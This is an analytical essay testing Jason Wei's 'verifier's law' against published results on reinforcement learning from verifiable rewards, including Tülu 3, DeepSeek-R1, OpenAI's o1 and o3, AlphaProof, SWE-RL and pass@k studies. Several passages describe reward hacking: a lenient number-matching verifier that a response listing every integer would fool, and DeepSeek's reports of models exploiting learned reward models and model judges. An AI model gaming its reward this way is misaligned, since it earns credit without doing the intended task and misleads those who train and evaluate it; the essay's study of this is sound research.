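# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as evidence for Jason Wei's verifier's law

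## What the law says and how training on verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards assigned by a program rather than a person. The model attempts a maths problem or a coding task, the program checks the result against an answer key or a set of tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed verifier's law, a generalisation about which tasks AI can learn, in a blog post on 15 July 2025, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to "how verifiable the task is", and that whatever is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI".

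### Five properties and an answer key

Wei starts from an asymmetry in some tasks, which are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

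Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Suppose someone proposes 204 as the answer to a competition problem. A checker who has only the problem will usually have to solve it to know whether 204 is right. Once somebody has solved it and written 204 in an answer key, a computer can check a million attempts by comparing numbers. Test cases do the same for code. The undated blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key "privileged information" and points out that without it, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as finding one. So in much of RLVR, answers are easy to check only because the problem comes with a key. The model has no key when it is given a new problem, so the training is useful only if the skill carries over.

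Wei ties the ease of training to five properties of a task:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is
- fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- scalable: a computer can check many solutions at once
- low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- continuous reward: the check ranks solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them

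Wei explains the law by how neural networks learn. Training adjusts the model's weights in small gradient steps, and a task with these properties allows many steps with a lot of signal in each. Wei also predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years". Another version of the post, on the blog page headed *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, uses the name "verifier's rule" and extends the idea to physical work such as finding a better catalyst, provided people build systems that measure the results quickly and at scale.

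The five properties are not independent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people irreducibly disagree about the right answer, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate, so a task without objective truth also has noisy verification. Most RLVR on mathematics lacks the fifth property, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei replies, correctly, that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples yields a continuous number, but that number grades a model across many problems. The fifth property requires a way to rank even two wrong answers to the same problem, which the average doesn't provide.

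### Tülu 3 and the replacement of the reward model

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduced the name RLVR and gave a complete recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. A base model has not yet been through the training stages that make it an assistant. The recipe first trains the model to imitate written examples (supervised fine-tuning), then trains it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred (preference tuning), and finally applies RLVR.

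Before RLVR, reinforcement learning on language models usually relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. A reward model can score anything, including essays and jokes. But its score is a guess, and a model that trains against a guess for long enough can learn to exploit the errors in it. Lambert and colleagues kept the training objective and swapped the reward model for a function v(x, y), which returns 10 if answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then maximises

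v(x, y) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets the price of drifting.

Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts. For 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the verifier takes the last number in the response and compares it with the correct answer. For 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, it extracts the answer more leniently. The other 14,973 prompts are instructions with a constraint that code can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and the corresponding benchmark is IFEval. When Lambert and colleagues graded models on MATH, accepting several answer formats instead of one sometimes raised the score by up to 10 points, even though the mathematics had not changed.

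The scores after each stage, in percent, were as follows (8B means eight billion parameters):

| Model | Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B | IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
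| 405B | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

RLVR raised nearly all scores, mostly by a little. On MATH, the 8B model gained 10.5 points from preference tuning and 1.7 from RLVR. The largest gain was 7.4 points, for the 405B model, but part of it recovered 3.5 points lost in the previous stage. That run used only MATH problems, which worked better at this size according to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B* page. It ended after 75 steps for lack of computing power, while the score was still rising.

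Lambert and colleagues also compared the verifier with a reward model, though never in a fully matched test. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made results noisier and gave lower GSM8K scores than using the verifier alone. They separately tried training on maths problems with feedback from a reward model. GSM8K scores barely changed and MATH scores fell, but they did not pursue this approach far.

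The verifier also had problems. Lowering β, which let the model drift further, tended to reduce average scores across all tests. The 8B model scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 24.3% on a new set of constraints, built like the old ones but with none in common. Meta's own 8B assistant showed a similar gap, so RLVR can't be the only cause. Still, a model can do well on the constraints in a test without having learned to follow instructions, so anyone applying Wei's law has to specify whether "the task" is satisfying those constraints or following instructions.

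### One update, worked through

Lambert and colleagues updated the model with an algorithm called PPO, which needs another network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares the model's answers with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used GRPO for its R1 model.

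The model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at one question, and each receives a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (word fragment) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each change keeps a single update from altering the model too much, and a KL penalty again keeps the model close to its starting point.

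Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets a value of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely, and the eight values sum to zero. A correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the eight were correct, its value would be +2.65.

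If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. With 64 attempts per question, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, it will still fail all 64 53% of the time. On a problem the model never solves, even a perfect verifier returns only zeros. Wei accepts this point in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, where imitation comes first, to get the model to a "nonzero pass rate". How trainable a task is therefore depends on what the base model can already do as well as on the verifier, and the five properties leave out the base model.

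GRPO does not need a verifier, either. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a learned reward model, and the trained 7B model still rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. This is evidence against any claim that this kind of training works only when a program checks the answers, at least in mathematics. Later work often uses a simple check. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for instance, a response earns 1 if the right number appears anywhere in it as a standalone number, and 0 otherwise. A response that listed every whole number up to 1,000 would earn the reward on many problems. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score from the verifier without doing the intended task.

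### AlphaEvolve trains nothing

Wei's main example of the law at work is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. It is not an example of RLVR. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores any candidate. The system gives Google's Gemini 2.0 models some earlier programs with their scores and prompts them for changes. It then runs the changed program, scores it and stores it for the next round. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Wei illustrates this kind of problem with the puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons.

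This search does not change Gemini's weights. There are no gradient steps, so the mechanism Wei offers for the law plays no part in the result. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that a computer can optimise what it can measure, but it is almost no evidence about how easily a model learns a task. It also doesn't need all five properties, since Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate, far more than "a few seconds". The evaluation function also takes work to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided it toward valid solutions.

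Other researchers have since added training to this kind of search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) compares runs with and without reinforcement learning, using two open models on four hard problems, and the runs with training did better throughout. A trained model also searched better than the original when its weights were fixed again, so it had learned something. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on one problem at a time, with 25,600 attempts and a cost of about $500 per problem. On a problem of Paul Erdős's where lower is better, they reached 0.380876, against 0.380924 for AlphaEvolve and 0.380927 for the best human result. They and AlphaEvolve used different models, so *ThetaEvolve* gives a cleaner comparison of search with and without training. Both papers support Wei on problems with a continuous reward, but success there means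 finding one excellent solution to one problem, which is much less than learning to do a kind of work.

### What could count as a test

Wei says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, but he gives units for neither. Ease of training could be measured in examples, computing time or money. Verifiability could also be measured in several ways. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counts the tool calls a model needs to find an answer on the web and the calls it needs to check one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how accurately models check answers with how accurately they solve the problems. By that measure AIME, a school mathematics competition, is among the easier things to verify, yet *Rethinking Verifiability* uses AIME as its example of problems that are hardly verifiable without the answer key. Accuracy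 at checking also rises with accuracy at solving, so a measure based on it partly reflects how good the models already are.

The phrase "possible to solve" makes the universal half of the law hard to refute. For example, the 617-digit numbers that protect much encrypted traffic have factors, which can be checked immediately by multiplying them. If AI never finds a practical way to factor these numbers, a defender of the law can say that the task was not possible to solve in the relevant sense. The forecast of "the next few years" does have a rough deadline, but it also contains the qualifier "solvable".

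Three narrower claims can fail:

1. Checkable tasks are trainable. Given a verifier and a model that sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning should improve the model. Reports on trained systems can test this, but they need not involve any hard-to-check task, meaning one whose results need slow, costly or disputed human judgement.
2. Checkable tasks improve faster than hard-to-check ones. Testing this takes measurements of both kinds of work over the same period.
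3. Trainability rises with each of the five properties. Here the right evidence is an experiment that changes one property and holds the rest still, for example by making a verifier err at a known rate.

Wei's own evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This fits the claim about trainability but is weak evidence for the claim about speed, because researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to check. Wei writes that a benchmark without the first four properties "would struggle to become popular". An older post on the same blog page notes that the popular ones grade by multiple choice, by checking a number or by running unit tests, and that benchmarks which take too much work to run never catch on. A list of solved benchmarks chosen this way would look the same whether or not AI was improving just as fast at hard-to-check work. Summarisation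 and translation may be two cases where it was. Wei recalls in the older post that language models got good at both faster than researchers could build good tests for them, "and so we stopped measuring those tasks".

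## What was reported for systems trained this way

The main evidence for the claim that checkable tasks are trainable is what AI developers reported in 2024 and 2025 about their own models. They reported large gains in mathematics and programming, though some disclosed very little about the training.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for o1, for an early version called o1-preview, and for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason this way:

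| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct in one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA physics, % | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| GPQA chemistry, % | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| GPQA biology, % | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |

OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and deprecated o1, so these scores are historical. Under Wei's law, one would expect gains on AIME and on Codeforces, a programming contest site where a computer runs each program against tests. The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are harder to explain by verifiability. All the questions are multiple choice, so a computer can mark biology as easily as physics, and GPT-4o scored about the same in both. Yet o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics and fewer than 8 points higher in biology. Perhaps the physics questions need more calculation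 and the biology questions more recall, a difference that Wei's five properties don't cover.

OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to open-ended prompts. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some natural language tasks. That pattern fits Wei's law, but it would also appear if OpenAI had done little training on writing. A verifier very probably supplied much of the reward for o1, but OpenAI did not say in its post what it rewarded or on which tasks.

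OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers two later systems. OpenAI made the first, o1-ioi, by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and could submit 50 per problem. A selection procedure written by people grouped the candidates by their outputs and ranked them. The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure did not pick them within the 50 submissions allowed.

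The second system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such hand-built selection procedure. OpenAI ran it on the same olympiad problems after the event, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal under the 50-submission limit. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a second program that was slower but simpler, and compared its outputs with those of the first. It had learned to make its own rough verifier for problems that came without one. Its Codeforces rating was 2,724, compared with 1,673 for o1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests, o3's solve rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's.

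OpenAI attributes these gains to reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe the rewards or the training problems, or say how much computing power it used. It also compared different generations of models. Contest scores depend heavily on how a system uses its attempts. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 informatics olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, by generating many candidate solutions and then clustering and ranking them.

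### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with an answer key or ran the code against tests. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

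During training, the share of AIME 2024 problems that R1-Zero solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The revised preprint and the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), both report these figures. These results are better evidence for trainability than o1's scores, because the reward is known and the same model is compared before and after training.

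The base model could already solve some AIME problems before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained it on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. R1-Zero's training may therefore have brought out reasoning that the base model had partly learned from that data.

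DeepSeek chose tasks by how easily it could check them. It left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them would have taken more computing power. Some verifiers took work to build. For 7,655 contest problems without public tests, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, then kept the tests that correct solutions passed and that exposed errors in wrong ones.

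The released model, R1, went through more stages than R1-Zero. After learning from a small set of worked examples, it had reinforcement learning on reasoning, then a round of imitation on about 800,000 samples, then a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The scores before and after the two rounds of reinforcement learning were:

| Test | Before reasoning round | After | Before final round | After |
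|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, % | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, % | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a language model acting as judge prefers an answer to a rival one. In the reasoning round, AIME rose by 15 points while AlpacaEval rose by 6 and ArenaHard fell by 4, which, taken alone, fits Wei's law well. But the largest percentage gains in the table came in the final round, when AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. In that round, DeepSeek trained on tasks without a verifier by adding rewards from a reward model trained on preferences, which it used for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

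Those gains are weak evidence of how much R1's answers improved for people, because DeepSeek built its preference data by having its own V3 model judge pairs of answers, using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 may have learned what a model judge likes, which is easier than learning to write well. DeepSeek also found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The final round does show that preference scores are easy to raise.

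DeepSeek's account of software engineering tasks concerns the second of Wei's properties, "fast to verify". Tests can check a bug fix, but running them on a real project takes a long time, which slowed training. DeepSeek therefore did little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks, and it gives this as the reason R1 was not much better at them than V3. On SWE-bench Verified, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 49.2%. This supports Wei's claim about speed, though DeepSeek did not run an experiment with faster tests. DeepSeek said later versions could reduce the delay by running the tests in parallel with other work.

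### AlphaProof

An answer key can't check a proof, but the programming language Lean can check one that is written in its own notation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the training as a loop:

1. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean.
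2. A network with 3 billion parameters proposed proof steps for a statement and estimated how hard the rest of the proof would be. A tree search used both to explore possible proofs.
3. Lean checked every step. Each step cost one point, so shorter proofs scored higher.
4. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted, and the search began again with the improved network.

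AlphaProof is a purer case of asymmetry of verification than R1-Zero, which needed an answer key, because no one had to know a proof in advance. Even bad translations of problems into formal statements were useful, because they could still be proved or disproved. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the problem in English.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained at test time. It generated many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and ran the same loop on them. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry because Lean's library covered it poorly. AlphaProof solved 33.2% of the problems with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7% with 12 hours of search, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of test-time training.

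At that largest budget it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Lean checks a combinatorics proof as strictly as an algebra proof, so the verifier can't account for the gap, and ease of training was not proportional to verifiability here. Differences in the training problems or in the kind of reasoning needed may explain the gap.

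Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the six problems, after two to three days of training on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

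### Proofs in ordinary language at the 2025 olympiad

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold, with proofs written in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI had published its own two days earlier. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on every score.

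OpenAI's Alexander Wei (not Jason Wei) wrote in a thread quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that IMO proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them meant "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, likewise credits general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools. An OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) said the model had "very little IMO-specific work".

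Google DeepMind's system also worked in ordinary language from start to finish, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*. The news article *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* adds that Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques and higher-quality "long answer" solutions. Neither company explained at the time how it scored proofs during training. A language model might have compared each proof with a reference solution, for example, which would serve as an answer key, or training on checkable answers might have carried over to proofs.

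If OpenAI's description is accurate, its result shows that training can work on tasks that aren't strictly verifiable. A proof in ordinary language has one of Wei's properties, objective truth, because competent graders agree about it, but a simple program can't check it quickly thousands of times. DeepSeek had left proofs out of its training for this reason only months earlier. Wei's law still holds if a model that grades proofs counts as a verifier, but then many other tasks, including some that now seem hard to check, would also count as verifiable. The score of 35 against AlphaProof's 28 doesn't show that looser rewards work better, because the problems and underlying models were different.

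### Training on software repairs

To turn software work into a training environment, the model's developer takes a bug that somebody has already fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix, and gives the model the bug report. The model edits the code without seeing the tests, which fail on the broken version. A computer then runs the tests, and the model earns the reward if they all pass.

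*DeepSeek-R1* describes 8,000 bug-fixing problems of roughly this kind, drawn from real GitHub issues. R1's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.6% to 44.6% in the reasoning round, but that round also trained on mathematics, science and logic, so the bug-fixing problems may account for little of the gain.

In *SWE-RL*, Yuxiang Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided having to run tests by rewarding a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model for writing changes similar to those people had made to public software. A malformed answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matched the human fix.

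This check is fast, runs at any scale and gives a continuous reward, but it is noisy. A working fix scores low if it is written differently from the human one, while a copy of the human fix with one wrong character scores close to 1 and may leave the bug in place. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues concede that the reward may discourage the model from finding other correct solutions.

They then tested repairs on SWE-bench Verified, giving the model the files that needed changing and one attempt per issue:

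| Model | Correct format, % | Issues fixed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% came from learning to produce well-formed edits. Of the issues for which it produced a well-formed edit, the original model fixed 44% (5.4/12.2) and the trained model fixed 36% (34.8/95.6). This doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repairs, because the original may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. Supervised fine-tuning is the fairer comparison, since it taught the format equally well and started from the same set of human fixes. Reinforcement learning outperformed it by 5.2 percentage points.

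The model reached its best score on the benchmark, 41.0%, when Yuxiang Wei and colleagues generated 500 fixes per issue and used tests written by the model to help choose one. They had trained the model without running tests but still needed to run them when using it.

Another version was trained with a reward of 1 for matching the human fix exactly and 0 for any other well-formed answer. Its average reward stayed near zero because exact matches almost never happened, and it ended up worse at repairs. This fits Wei's fifth property, continuous reward. But exact matching also rejects every correct fix that is written differently, so the experiment changed how noisy the reward was as well as whether it was continuous.

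Training on text similarity improved the model, so a noisy check can be good enough when it is fast and takes little compute. It is unclear whether running tests would have worked better. R1 scored higher on the benchmark, at 49.2%, but it has nearly ten times as many parameters and also had other training.

### Results that came before the law

Most of this evidence is older than the law. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's olympiad result in July 2024, a year before Jason Wei's post of 15 July 2025. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the reports on R1, o3 and SWE-RL first appeared in January and February 2025. Wei's post opens with the premise that reinforcement learning "finally works in a general sense". He had co-created o1 at OpenAI before moving to Meta, according to the investment firm Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*. These successes helped inspire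 the law, so they can't count as confirmed predictions.

The 2025 IMO results came out within a week of the post. They don't test a forecast either, because the training was already over, and they concern proofs that OpenAI calls hard to verify.

These reports also lack a controlled comparison. None of these developers trained two copies of one model with equal effort and computing power, one on checkable tasks and the other on hard-to-check tasks, and measured both fairly. DeepSeek came closest in the final round of training R1, but it trained one model on both kinds of task and measured writing with a judge much like the one used to produce its reward. Developers are also more likely to publish a training run that worked than one that failed, so failures on checkable tasks may be missing from these reports.

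## What controlled training experiments show

Researchers test how much the verifier contributes to gains like R1-Zero's by changing one part of training and keeping the rest the same. Nearly all of these experiments use open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

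Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 50%.

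Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Because more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that current RLVR adds no new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

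The drop at large k may come partly from training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the 5th and 20th pass, pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Plain GRPO doesn't update the model when every attempt fails, so this method needs an update that pushes the model away from failed attempts.

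In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models. They also tested a version in which each model first imitated a stronger model's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability, then went through RLVR on problems chosen for their difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. They also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) likewise recommends longer training, but with updates only from the worse attempts in each group, which keeps the model's answers more varied.

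The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's prior training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model, but mostly improved pass@1 when the model had already seen worked solutions to the same questions.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests models on 1,060 new competition problems that they are unlikely to have seen. For two 1.5B models, it confirms that the base model overtakes the trained one somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but it finds no such crossover for two 7B models. In separate runs with up to 4,096 attempts, models trained with GRPO fell behind the base model from about 200 attempts, while models trained by imitation stayed ahead throughout. The losses came from a minority of problems on which the trained model had settled on a wrong answer.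 Performance on other problems of the same initial difficulty improved several-fold.

An increase in pass@k doesn't by itself show that a model has gained new abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through training on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think the model only learned to use what it already knew, because the difference between sound reasoning and reasoning with planted mistakes became no clearer in its internal activations.

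This dispute matters little for the claim that checkable tasks are trainable, because a model that learns to solve a problem reliably has improved, even if it could already solve it once in a hundred tries. It matters more for Wei's prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model limits what training can achieve, even with a perfect verifier.

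### Rewards that ignore the answer

Some models improve even when the reward does not depend on correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), cited in Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely for putting an answer in a box, the usual notation for a final answer in mathematics. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. They also found large gains from random rewards in Qwen models, but not in other model families.

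A random reward carries no information about the answer, so the verifier can't explain those gains. Training may have strengthened habits Qwen already had that happen to help. Alternatively, the test problems may have been in Qwen's earlier training data (contamination), as MATH problems have been public for years, and the new training may have made Qwen better at recalling their answers. Either explanation would account for the difference between model families.

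A gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 is weak evidence for Wei's law unless the experiment also includes a run with an uninformative reward. Many RLVR experiments use Qwen models and lack such a run.

### A verifier against a model's judgement

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested directly whether the verifier is needed. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, and varied the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a check against the correct answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which never saw the correct answer. The scores, in percent, were:

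| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
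| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores barely depended on either choice. RLVR on mathematics scored 14.3% on AIME, compared with 11.7% for chat training with a reward model. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8B model, RLVR scored 13.5% and chat training scored 15.7%.

Scores on the open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, depended on both the training prompts and the source of reward, and were highest when chat prompts were combined with a reward model. Training on mathematics problems with only a verifier still raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so Yin and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that open-ended gains require a reward model. A second model judge gave much lower scores, 8.9% for the mathematics-trained model and 21.9% for the chat-trained one, but the ranking was the same.

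These results fit poorly with Wei's law. Mathematics is easy to verify, yet the verifier added little to what a reward model could do. Training also produced large gains on chat, which no program can check. A defender of the law could reply that the reward model had learned to recognise good mathematics and so worked as a noisy verifier. In a Qwen model, almost any reward may produce part of the gain that all these runs share, and no run used an uninformative reward to test this.

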